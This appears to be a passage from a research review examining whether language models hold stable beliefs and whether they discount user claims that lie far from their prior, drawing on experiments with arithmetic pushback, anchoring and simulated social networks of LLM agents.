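There would be little point in choosing among candidates for the prior if every way of asking gave a different opinion. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could account for many different answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, guessing players' secret roles in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked the model 16 questions, some calling for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

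For the most capable models, these predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision. A stated probability is therefore a reasonable measure of the prior, at least in capable models.

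However, that prior may be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about each case several times from scratch, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before them. The average over fresh conversations can therefore differ from the opinion a model has reached in the conversation where the user objects.

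Longer contexts can shift answers much further. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared models' answers in an empty context with their answers to the same questions after other text had built up. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after long reading. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of the choices it made when it had to act. This difference fits poorly with the idea that one belief governs both.

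A model can hold a belief and still change its mind after an argument, as people do. A change caused by irrelevant or meaningless material is stronger evidence that the model held no belief. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found that unfamiliar, artificially generated statements often led the models to retract more than half of their beliefs. Familiar fictional statements generally caused less disruption.

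Two beliefs with the same probability may also differ in how easily they give way. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as the share of other statements $x$, among those the model does not reject, for which

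$$\Pr(P\mid x)>t,$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something. They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Among beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

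This is a problem for any rule that predicts resistance from one number, so an experimenter who compares near and distant claims has to check that the opinions those claims contradict are equally stable. The problem does not by itself refute Bayes' rule, which allows the same challenge to be stronger evidence against one claim than against another.

### Whether updates are predictable from the prior

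Bayesian reasoners can't predict the direction of their own updates, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. Over many questions, they fitted a straight line to the change in belief, $\Delta b$, as a function of the earlier belief $b$:

$$\Delta b=\beta_1 b+\beta_0+\text{error}.$$

Bayes' rule requires a slope $\beta_1$ of zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same test and treats a negative slope as over-reaction.

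He and colleagues applied it to models reasoning step by step, and had another model rate how confident the text was at each stage. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, and averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for disputed opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView. On the forum questions, the change per step would therefore be about 8 points higher for a belief at 90% than for one at 10%. In forecasting, steeper slopes went with less accurate predictions. However, a model may simply write more firmly as it approaches a conclusion, which the rating model would record as growing confidence.

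These results concern a model's own reasoning, and the same test would mislead if applied to pushback. If a Bayesian thinks users are right 70% of the time and users dispute every answer, a belief of 80% falls to 63% and a belief of 20% rises to 37%. The slope of the change in belief against the prior belief is about −0.56, so a correct reasoner seems to overreact severely. This happens because the researcher has decided in advance which way the evidence will point. The test is fair only if users sometimes agree and are right about as often as the model has reason to expect.

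### Whether the rule needs a belief

The best reason to say that models have beliefs is that it helps predict what they do. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if its actions fit that description well enough, and Smolin and Wilder's most capable models meet this standard, at least on the tasks in their study. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, relies on a similar idea. It checks for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass these checks more often. However, a model's opinion can depend on the line of reasoning it happens to produce, and its words and actions can shift by different amounts. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything.

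Discounting by distance does not require settling this dispute. The rule needs a quantity that an experimenter can measure before the pushback and that ranks claims by distance in much the same order however the experimenter asks. The model's stated answer could be that quantity. If replies depended only on the gap between the user's number and the last number the model had written, the rule would be true without involving belief.

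Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes, so the term fits less well if a model defends an answer only to stay consistent with the text. An experimenter could test for this by inserting an answer the model would rarely give and presenting it as the model's own. If the model defends the inserted answer as firmly as one it chose itself, it is staying consistent with the text. If it readily gives up the inserted answer but defends its own, an opinion from outside the conversation is affecting its replies, and distance is better measured from that opinion.

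## Whether claims a model finds unlikely move it less

Bayes' rule and discounting both predict that a model will seldom adopt claims it finds unlikely, but only discounting predicts that such claims will shift its log-odds less. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured adoption and shift separately. They cite ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou on conflicts between a model's prior and external evidence, as evidence that uptake varies with the strength of the prior, which is consistent with both accounts.

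### Why discounting implies a prior weight above one

Suppose a model gives a user's claim log-odds of $S$ before hearing it, and hearing it adds $g(S)$. The final log-odds are

$$M=S+g(S).$$

If the claim keeps its full force however unlikely it is, $g(S)$ is some constant $e$, and each unit of $S$ carries over as one unit of $M$. Discounting means that $g(S)$ shrinks as $S$ falls. In the simplest case it shrinks steadily, so that $g(S)=e+kS$ with $k$ above zero, and then

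$$M=(1+k)S+e.$$

The multiplier on $S$ is the prior weight, and discounting raises it above one. A steady discount can't continue forever, because a sufficiently unlikely claim would backfire. If the shift instead levels off at zero, the prior weight never drops below one, and it returns to one for claims so unlikely that the model ignores them.

A claim with prior log-odds of −4 has a probability of about 2%. Suppose a user asserts it, and is about 20 times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false, which makes the assertion evidence worth +3. With a prior weight of 1, the final log-odds are −1, a probability of about 27%. With a weight of 0.5 they are +1, or about 73%, and with a weight of 1.3 they are −2.2, or about 10%. The table adds a more likely claim and a less likely one.

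| Prior log-odds | Weight 1: final probability (shift) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0.88 (3.0) | 0.92 (3.5) | 0.85 (2.7) |
| −4 | 0.27 (3.0) | 0.73 (5.0) | 0.10 (1.8) |
| −8 | 0.007 (3.0) | 0.27 (7.0) | 0.0006 (0.6) |

In all three columns the less likely claim ends up with the lower probability, so a model with any of these weights would adopt it less often. As the claim gets less likely, the shift stays the same with a weight of 1, grows with 0.5 and shrinks with 1.3.

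Statistical analysis of adoption rates doesn't solve this problem. A model that always gives its most probable answer adopts a claim once the claim's probability passes a threshold, so regressing adoption on prior log-odds recovers the prior weight only up to an unknown scale. To measure the weight, an experimenter has to read the model's probabilities before and after presenting the claim.

### Measuring support before the claim

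Kawada and Kellis's main experiment tested nine open-weight models, with roughly 4 to 70 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 (correct answer 127). For each wrong value, they calculated the probability that the model would give it as the answer, first with only the question in the prompt and then with the wrong value added. Within each problem, they measured how the log-odds of the wrong value versus the correct answer after the claim depended on the same log-odds before it. The slope of that relation is the prior weight.

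The wrong values lay at a range of distances from the correct answer. When the correct answer was 127, the nearest wrong value was 128. Three others (137, 157 and 217) kept the correct last digit, and each was paired with a value about equally far away that changed it (138, 156 and 216). The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers in it, so it is easy to check. Without the matched pairs, a model that used this check might seem to be responding to distance. The final value, 74, came from a different problem.

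Each problem also had three tasks. In the generation task, the model answered with no value shown. Kawada and Kellis drew 48 answers per problem to see how often it was right and which mistakes it tended to make. In the checking task, it judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In the use task, it answered the original question after a user or a tool had supplied the value.

The use task differs from pushback because the user's sentence, such as "For reference, my calculator showed 137", came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer to defend. The experiment therefore uses the answer distribution as the prior and does not test consistency with an earlier reply. The main arithmetic prompts also required a number with no working, and the models' step-by-step thinking was turned off.

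### Favoured errors and the prior weight

All nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if they already favoured it. Kawada and Kellis compared each model's most common mistake on a problem with wrong values the model had never produced. These values were matched to the mistake for distance from the truth and for whether they kept the last digit. Gemma-4-31B adopted its favoured error in 65.4% of cases and the matched values in 6.4%. The difference was smallest in Qwen3-4B, at about 6 percentage points, because it also adopted over 90% of the matched values.

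Each model gave the favoured error a higher probability than the correct answer on most problems, from 77% to 96% depending on the model. A user who suggested that error was usually agreeing with the model, which partly explains the high adoption rate.

The prior weights suggest the opposite of discounting. They were all between 0.20 and 0.65 when Kawada and Kellis pooled the two sources, and between 0.30 and 0.85 for user sentences alone.

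| Model | Both sources | User sentence | Tool result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

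For example, suppose a user suggests two wrong values in separate conversations, one with prior log-odds of −4 against the correct answer and the other with −8. A weight of one keeps the final log-odds 4 apart. Llama-3.3-70B's weight for user sentences shrinks that gap to 3.4 and Qwen3-4B's shrinks it to 1.2, whereas discounting would have widened it beyond 4.

Gemma-4-31B shows how a claim can shift more but be adopted less often. On a subset of 300 problems, its prior weight for a user's sentence was 0.49, and the sentence added about 5.6 to the log-odds of the claim against the truth. With these values, a claim that starts at −10 would shift by 10.7 to about +0.7, and the model would usually adopt it. A claim that starts at −15 would shift further, by 13.3, but the model would usually not adopt it because it would still end at about −1.8.

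Other kinds of problem gave similar results. Across word problems, logic puzzles and physics problems, with three more models added, the prior weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. These results make it hard to guess what larger models would do. In arithmetic, the weight rose towards one with model size within each family, but on logic puzzles it was 0.17 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.41 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

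### When an unlikely claim deserves a larger shift

A prior weight below one seems to show that models undervalue what they already believed. That is how Kawada and Kellis interpret it, but the conclusion depends on the mistakes a source is likely to make. Suppose a source is right with probability $r$, and when the truth is $y$, a share $\nu(v\mid y)$ of its errors consists of the value $v$. If it reports $v$, Bayes' rule shifts the log-odds of $v$ against $y$ by

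$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}-\log\nu(v\mid y).$$

The second term gives more weight to claims that would be unusual mistakes. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time. If one in ten of its errors on this problem is 137, a report of 137 should raise the log-odds of 137 against 127 by 4.5. If only one in a thousand of its errors is 613, a report of 613 should raise the log-odds of 613 against 127 by 9.1. The report of 613 is stronger evidence because few people would arrive at that number by mistake. Even so, the prior probability of 613 may be low enough that 127 remains more likely.

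A perfect Bayesian who doubts a source gives the prior a weight of exactly one only if, on a given problem, the source is equally likely to make any of the errors being compared. The slope that Kawada and Kellis estimate has a benchmark of one only under the same assumption, which may not hold because people and models often make the same mistakes. If the share of a source's errors that fall on a value is proportional to the model's own probability for that value raised to a power $b$, a perfect Bayesian's measured weight is $1-b$. With $b=0.5$, a mistake that the model considers 100 times less likely than another is 10 times rarer in the source, and the weight is 0.5.

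A weight below one could therefore be reasonable, but this explanation doesn't fit the difference between users and tools well. A tool's errors should resemble the model's less than a person's errors do, so the weight for tools should be closer to one. In all nine models, the weight was lower for tools than for users.

Shared mistakes could also hide some discounting. If the model expects the source's errors to follow the model's own habits with $b=0.5$, and also discounts unlikely claims enough to raise its weight by 0.3, the measured slope would be 0.8. Any $b$ above 0.15 would conceal discounting at Llama-3.3-70B's slope of 0.85 on user sentences, while Qwen3-4B's slope of 0.30 would require a $b$ above 0.70. An experimenter could rule this out by telling the model that the source picks its wrong answers at random and showing it a record of such errors.

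The same formula helps judge whether the models moved too far. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors spread evenly over 1,000 values, any report should produce a shift of 9.1. On the 300-problem subset, after allowing for the reduced prior weight, a user's sentence raised the shown value by a median of 7 in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Qwen3-4B. A shift of 7 isn't obviously excessive when the user is reporting a calculator's output. A shift of 27 would be reasonable only if the user were hundreds of billions of times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false.

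### Whether the slope is too low

Errors in measuring the prior could also produce a low slope. If the measured log-odds are a noisy version of the ones that matter, the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to the share of their variation that is not noise. Kawada and Kellis compared their probability measure with how often the models gave each answer in the 48 samples, and put this share at 0.38 to 0.58. Dividing Gemma-4-31B's weight of 0.61 for user sentences by its share of 0.58 gives 1.05, about what Bayes' rule requires. For Llama-3.3-70B, even the highest share, 0.58, would raise the weight from 0.85 to about 1.5, which would look like discounting.

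This correction is probably too large. With 48 samples, a value the model would give once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one it would give once in a million, so some of the disagreement comes from the samples. Any quirk that makes a particular number easy for the model to write should affect that number's probability before and after the claim, which pushes the slope towards one. For Qwen3-4B, dividing the user weight by 0.38 gives only 0.79. Measurement error could therefore remove the evidence against discounting in some models, but it is unlikely to explain the result in all nine.

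The claims also covered a limited range, though more in numerical distance than in probability. Most values on the ladder were within 90 of the correct answer, so the test didn't include claims as far off as five million for 4 × 28 + 15. But the matched wrong values were already very unlikely, with a typical probability between about one in 7,000 and one in 27 million, depending on the model.

Kawada and Kellis also reported that the slope was nearly constant over the range tested, with a curvature of at most 0.02 per squared unit of log-odds. But that limit still allows the slope to change by 0.4 over 10 units, so discounting might begin at the far end of the range in the models with the highest weights.

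A low slope might also have little to do with the claim. Raising every probability to a power below one flattens the whole distribution, and extra text in a prompt might have the same effect regardless of its content. Kim and colleagues found that models' probabilities can drift when a question is merely repeated. An experimenter could check this by adding a message that proposes no answer and measuring how much of the original log-odds remains.

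### What numerical distance adds

These prior weights concern how improbable a claim is, and a model could still respond separately to the size of an error. The arithmetic ladder gives a rough idea of the effect of size. When the last digit was correct, Llama-3.1-8B adopted a value 10 above the truth in 63% of cases and one 30 above in 58%. When the last digit was wrong, the rates were 36% for a value 11 above and 28% for one 29 above. Making the error about three times as large therefore lowered adoption by 5 to 8 percentage points, while getting the last digit wrong lowered it by 27 to 30.

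In eight of the nine models, a wrong answer one above the truth was less persuasive than the matched values, even though most of those were further from the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the rate was 42% for the answer one above the truth and 63% for the matched values. This comparison is confounded too, because adding one always changes the last digit.

Holding the model's prior support fixed would better isolate the effect of distance. Kawada and Kellis did this in a combined analysis of word problems and logic puzzles, but the result was too imprecise to be useful. The estimated effect of a larger discrepancy on the log-odds of adoption was +0.29, with a standard error of 2.3.

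The word problems covered a wider range of wrong answers. For a problem whose answer was 71, the wrong values included 70, 64, 36 and 7 on one side and 72, 78, 142 and 710 on the other. Models accepted near misses most often and the correct answer divided by ten least often. The prior weights on word problems were between 0.13 and 0.65, so the simplest explanation is that the models already considered an answer of 7 very unlikely, rather than that they discounted it for its distance. An average slope could still hide an extra penalty for errors of that size.

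Measuring only whether a model adopts a value also misses partial movement. When a prompt contained a wrong value, the probabilities of other values changed too, and sometimes the correct answer became more likely. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, showing them a slightly wrong value raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%.

Research on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, records how far the estimate itself moves. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 11 models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the number. In other trials they mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on some number before asking an unrelated question. They found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, with the lowest rates in two reasoning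 models. For the first kind of question, they measured its strength as

$$\left|\frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor}-\text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor}-\text{low anchor}}\right|.$$

This resembles the share of the gap closed, but two anchors per question are too few to show whether the pull weakens with distance. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) also used one low and one high anchor per question, and found a pull in both directions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It cites earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, but remained susceptible when they had low confidence, even if they were accurate. A slot machine gives no evidence about the answer, so the correct shift is zero at every distance. Repeating the experiment with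 many anchors would show how much a number moves an estimate merely by being in the prompt.

That pull might explain part of the response to a user's claim, depending on the model. When Kawada and Kellis attributed the same numbers to an unrelated problem, Llama-3.1-8B's adoption of them fell from 86% to 33%, so its response depended heavily on someone having proposed the number as an answer. But in Qwen3-8B, the number's probability rose more when it was attributed to the unrelated problem than when it was proposed as an answer.

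### Claims the model itself rejects

A model can also find a claim unlikely by judging it wrong when asked, and this has a separate effect. Kawada and Kellis measured the log-odds that each model gave to "correct" over "incorrect" when asked to check an arithmetic answer. Among values with the same prior support, a user's claim produced a larger shift if the model was more inclined to call it correct, with each extra unit of log-odds adding between 0.23 and 0.57 to the shift.

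The models seem to give less weight to some claims they doubt, but the prior probability of the answer doesn't drive this. It isn't necessarily a bias, since a careful reasoner should use any new information it gets from checking. However, four of the nine models were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in this check, so it gave them poor information.

On logic puzzles, a model's verdict on a solution made almost no difference to whether it adopted that solution. The task was to set each variable to true or false so that every condition held. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 invalid solutions it was asked to check when it was allowed to work through the conditions. When it was asked to solve the puzzles and a user or tool supplied the same solutions, it adopted every one. All twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions they had rejected.

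The use task didn't let models reason before answering, which may explain much of this. Some of the science problems did, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. Gemma-4-31B was the exception. On electrical circuits and gene sequences, it adopted wrong answers in 93% of cases without reasoning, compared with 45% when its reasoning was relatively short and 21% when it was long. In Lee's experiment on bare challenges, room to reason also changed the outcome. A prior weight measured on one-line answers may therefore poorly predict how a model responds when it recalculates before replying.

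### Two messages in a row

The prior weight also predicts how successive messages combine, because each one acts on the log-odds left by the last. If two independent sources each support the claim that starts at −4 with evidence worth +3, a weight of one moves the log-odds to −1 and then to 2, so both messages add 3. With a weight of 0.5, the log-odds go to 1 and then to 3.5, so the first message adds 5 and the second adds 2.5. With discounting, at a weight of 1.3, the second message adds more than the first, about 2.3 compared with 1.8, because the claim is no longer so unlikely when the second message arrives.

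Kawada and Kellis tested this on 300 arithmetic problems per model, using a user's sentence and a tool result. In every model, the second message added less than it would have alone. The reduction was 39% to 71% of the first message's shift, while the single-message weights had predicted 47% to 91%.

This result is inconclusive because a Bayesian might also give a second message less weight if the sources could share an error. The models made some allowance for repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, one tool report shifted the log-odds by 15.5, and eight identical copies shifted them by 14.9. In Gemma-4-E4B, the shift grew from 22.6 to 28.6, far less than eight independent reports would justify.

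The order of conflicting messages is a better test, because a Bayesian with fixed views about both sources reaches the same belief whichever message comes first. Suppose a model starts undecided and receives a message of +3 followed by one of −3. With a prior weight of 0.5 it ends at −1.5, favoring the later message. With a weight of 1.3 it ends at +0.9, favoring the earlier one. Discounting unlikely claims in this way therefore implies primacy, while underweighting the earlier opinion implies recency.

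All nine models showed a recency effect, though a smaller one than their prior weights predicted. The later message was also closer to the model's answer, which might have given it more influence regardless of what the model believed beforehand.

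## How opinion change depends on distance in simulated discussions

The results that look most like discounting by distance come from simulated social networks, in which language models play users who read one another's posts. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies recommendation algorithms, but it first tests how a single post changes an opinion. Models changed their opinions most often after a post from an author whose opinion was moderately distant from their own, and rarely after one from the far end of the scale.

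### A peak at moderate distance

The topic was remote work. Opinions ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, each with a verbal label such as "leaning against". One call to a model produced a short post expressing the sender's opinion. The model playing the recipient then received the post, its own current opinion, a description of how stubborn it was and a note on whether it had a connection to the sender. It chose a label for its new opinion, with no memory of earlier posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues ran every combination of sender's opinion, recipient's opinion and five levels of stubbornness ten times, for about 6,000 replies per model.

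The chance of an opinion change rose with distance, peaked at 0.4 to 0.6, and then fell. The table gives the chance at the maximum distance of 2 and the effect of stubbornness averaged over all distances.

| Model | Chance of change at distance 2 | Chance of change, least to most stubborn | Average size of change, least to most stubborn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.17 | 0.64 to 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.07 |
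| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.78 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.08 |

The average change sizes include replies that left the opinion unchanged. Dividing them by the chance of a change gives the average size when the opinion did change: 0.25 to 0.35 for the least stubborn recipients, and just above the smallest possible step of 0.2 for the most stubborn. If changes at the maximum distance were about as large, GPT-4.1-mini moved by only about 0.02 on average at that distance, or 1% of the gap.

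The curve peaks and then declines, as in Baker's exponential and sweet-spot models, but it counts opinion changes in either direction, whereas those models describe how far an opinion moves towards an observation. After a post from the opposite side, recipients moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases for DeepSeek, 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 31% for GPT-4.1-mini. A recipient already at −1 or 1 can't move any further that way, so at a distance of 2, where the two parties are at opposite ends of the scale, the only possible change is towards the sender. This may explain part of the decline.

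The effect of distance is also hard to separate from the effect of how extreme the recipient's opinion is, because the scale has endpoints. At distances of 1.6 or more, every recipient is at least 0.6 from neutral. One could separate the two effects by looking only at recipients who start at −1 and comparing their replies as the sender's opinion goes from −0.8 to 1.

Tone may add to the problem, because the instructions for writing posts called for a more decisive tone when the sender's view was stronger. In a separate test with GPT models, adding one dismissive sentence to a post, without changing the opinion it expressed, cut the average movement towards the sender from 0.23 to 0.06.

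The coarse scale might explain why the chance of a change rises at first, but it can't explain why the chance later falls. If a recipient always closed 20% of the gap, it would move by 0.04 at a distance of 0.2, and the nearest label would be the one it already had. At a distance of 0.6 it would move by 0.12, and the nearest label would be one step away. The recorded chance of a change would rise even though the recipient treated both posts alike.

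The most serious problem is that the recipient's instructions nearly describe the curve. They said that a convincing post may persuade, especially if its view is close to the recipient's, and that a strongly opposing post can provoke resistance. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues presented these reactions as possibilities, not requirements, and the models still had to determine when each applied. But only repeating the simulation without those lines could show that the models discount distant posts without being prompted to.

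### Distance terms in fitted rules

Other researchers have fitted formal rules to whole discussions, which lets them directly compare rules with and without a distance term. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated groups of 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each group consisted of copies of one small Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. Each agent started with an assigned opinion and saw up to ten posts at a time from its neighbours in a network. A separate program scored the opinion in each post by comparing it with statements for and against.

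The rules they fitted are all versions of

$$z_i'=\lambda_{\text{self}}\,z_i+\lambda_{\text{neigh}}\sum_j h_{ij}z_j+\lambda_0\,z_i(0)+\lambda_b\,b,\qquad h_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma|z_i-z_j|}}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,e^{-\gamma|z_i-z_k|}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is agent $i$'s current opinion, $z_i(0)$ its initial opinion, $b$ a default stance that all agents share, and $A_{ij}$ the rate at which agent $i$ sees posts from agent $j$. The four weights $\lambda$ add up to one. If only the first two are above zero and the distance term $\gamma$ is zero, the rule is DeGroot averaging, in which agents average their own opinion with their neighbours'. If $\lambda_0$ is also above zero, it is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which agents stay partly attached to their initial opinions. When $\gamma$ is above zero, agents give more weight to neighbours whose opinions resemble their own.

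For each model and topic, Probine and colleagues fitted the rules to 24 discussions and used them to predict eight others. When they added the distance term to DeGroot averaging, the effect on the error in the predicted average opinion ranged from a 2% increase to a 15% reduction. They describe the change as a few percent at most, but the errors they report imply this wider range. Once the rule included a default stance, adding the distance term changed the error by no more than 2%. The default stance cut the error by up to 88%. The distance term probably helped DeGroot averaging by reproducing some of the drift towards the default stance.

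However, the main version of this rule can't describe how a language model discounts a single user's claim. It only sets how an agent divides weight among its neighbours, and a user is usually the only other party in the conversation. Suppose an agent has one neighbour 0.2 away and another 1.0 away. With $\gamma=2$, the nearer one gets 83% of the weight that the agent gives its neighbours, and the further one gets 17%. If the further neighbour is the only one, it gets all of that weight, however large $\gamma$ is.

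For two of the nine combinations of model and topic, Probine and colleagues also fitted a version in which an agent's own opinion is weighted against its neighbours'. In this version, a lone neighbour with a distant opinion would have less influence, as discounting by distance requires. Adding the distance term did not improve the predictions. For Gemma on vaccines, it raised the error in the predicted average opinion from 0.192 to 0.213. For Llama on climate change, the fitted distance effect was zero.

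This is fairly weak evidence against discounting, because the neighbours had little influence to discount. In the full rule, the neighbours' fitted weight was between 0.004 and 0.17, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for the default stance. Probine and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which bounded confidence described single steps of opinion change well.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested bounded confidence against other rules in newer models. Ten copies of a model, each given a one-sentence persona, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds and answered six survey questions after every round. The candidate rules were no change, DeGroot averaging, Friedkin–Johnsen, bounded confidence, a drift towards one common point and a pull towards the ends of the scale. Djurdjevac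 Conrad and colleagues chose among them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

Bounded confidence was not the preferred rule for any of the six models. Friedkin–Johnsen fitted best for gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, the common drift for gemini-3.7-flash, and the pull towards the ends for claude-sonnet-5. For claude-sonnet-4-5, the leading rules were too close to separate. The best rule beat the next best by 3.0 BIC points for gpt-4.1 and 18.5 for claude-opus-5, or odds of about 4.5 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 by a standard approximation. Bounded confidence must have trailed by at least that much for those two models. But bounded confidence has a hard cut-off, and none of the candidate rules included a gradual discount like Baker's. Brockers and colleagues assumed a pull proportional to distance and tested neither a hard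 cut-off nor a gradual discount.

In another condition, agents named the peers they took seriously and then heard only from those peers. For gpt-4.1, the peers left out were on average 0.49 further from the agent's own opinion than the peers kept. The difference was 0.33 for claude-sonnet-5, 0.17 for gemini-3.7-flash and about zero for the other three models. Distance seems to affect whom some models choose to listen to, even though a distance cut-off doesn't describe how they respond to the opinions they hear. A chatbot replying to a user can't choose whom to listen to in this way.

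Agents' opinions can change even without discussion. When claude-opus-5 agents heard from nobody and only answered the survey again each round, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14, compared with 0.16 when they held discussions. For gpt-4.1 agents, it rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it. Someone who fitted a rule only to the discussions would attribute the claude-opus-5 agents' convergence to mutual influence, even though their opinions converged just as much without it.

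Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the consensus a group of models reached depended little on their starting opinions, and much more on the subject and the models' own biases. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe influence in groups of different models as driven by proximity, but the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules they fitted give each pair of agents a fixed weight. Fixed weights can't show whether a model is influenced by similar opinions or by particular other models.

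### When distant opinions persuade more

If models discounted distant views, they should accept them less often than near ones, whichever side the views come from. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents debate whether a ship whose parts have all been replaced is still the same ship. They chose this puzzle because it has no scientific answer for the models to default to. Agents held opinions from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its view, and the listener's opinion moved one point closer if it accepted the argument, one point away if it rejected it, and not at all if it ignored it.

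Cau and colleagues first concluded that the agents were sycophantic. For a revised version, they calculated how often agents accepted views at different distances above and below their own. Agents based on Mistral-7B accepted more than 60% of views that were more favourable to the statement than their own, but as few as 20% of those that were less favourable. Llama-3-8B agents also preferred the more favourable views, but by a smaller margin. Acceptance of these views rose with distance. The published paper, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that the agents showed neither indiscriminate agreement nor bounded confidence.

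This is directional discounting, but the direction doesn't depend on what the agent already thinks. It resembles Baker's exponential model, in which a person distrusts high readings whatever their own opinion. Mistral agents drifted towards agreement whether the statement said the ship was the same or different, so they seem to have favoured whatever statement they were discussing. Llama agents mostly came to agree that the ship is the same and mildly disagreed that it is different, which looks more like a default stance.

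The design can't show how far a distant view moves an opinion, because every accepted view moves it exactly one point. An accepted view closes the whole gap if it is one point away, but only a sixth of the gap if it is six points away. So the share of the gap closed would fall with distance even if the agents accepted every view they heard.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) used a similar set-up but started every agent at one end of the scale or the other. Agents based on Llama 3.2 3B often moved away from their extreme positions, while those based on Gemma 3 4B hardly moved in 100 rounds. Because all the Gemma agents' disagreements were at the maximum distance, the experiment can't show whether they would have responded more to closer opinions. They did begin to move when told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours,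 at least in networks where the two camps mixed.

### Models portraying people

In most of these experiments, the models were playing characters. A model asked to play a stubborn opponent of remote work may give the reply it predicts such a person would give. Its training text contains many descriptions of people who refuse to change their minds when contradicted, so it could reproduce people's confirmation bias without having the bias itself.

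There is good evidence that the role affects the result. In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' experiment, describing the recipient as very set in its view instead of very open cut the chance of an opinion change by about a third to a half. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-Based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that their agents tended to reach a consensus in line with the science. The researchers induced confirmation bias by adding it to the prompt. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes prompts as "soft" parameters that shape how agents reason and interact.

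The personas in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' study had a similar effect. With personas that were firm but not committed, the standard deviation of gemini-3.7-flash agents' opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.21. With committed personas, such as a climate scientist who considers the subsidies a moral necessity, two camps stayed apart and the final standard deviation was 0.71. The committed agents began in two camps rather than spread evenly along the scale, so the persona may not account for the whole difference.

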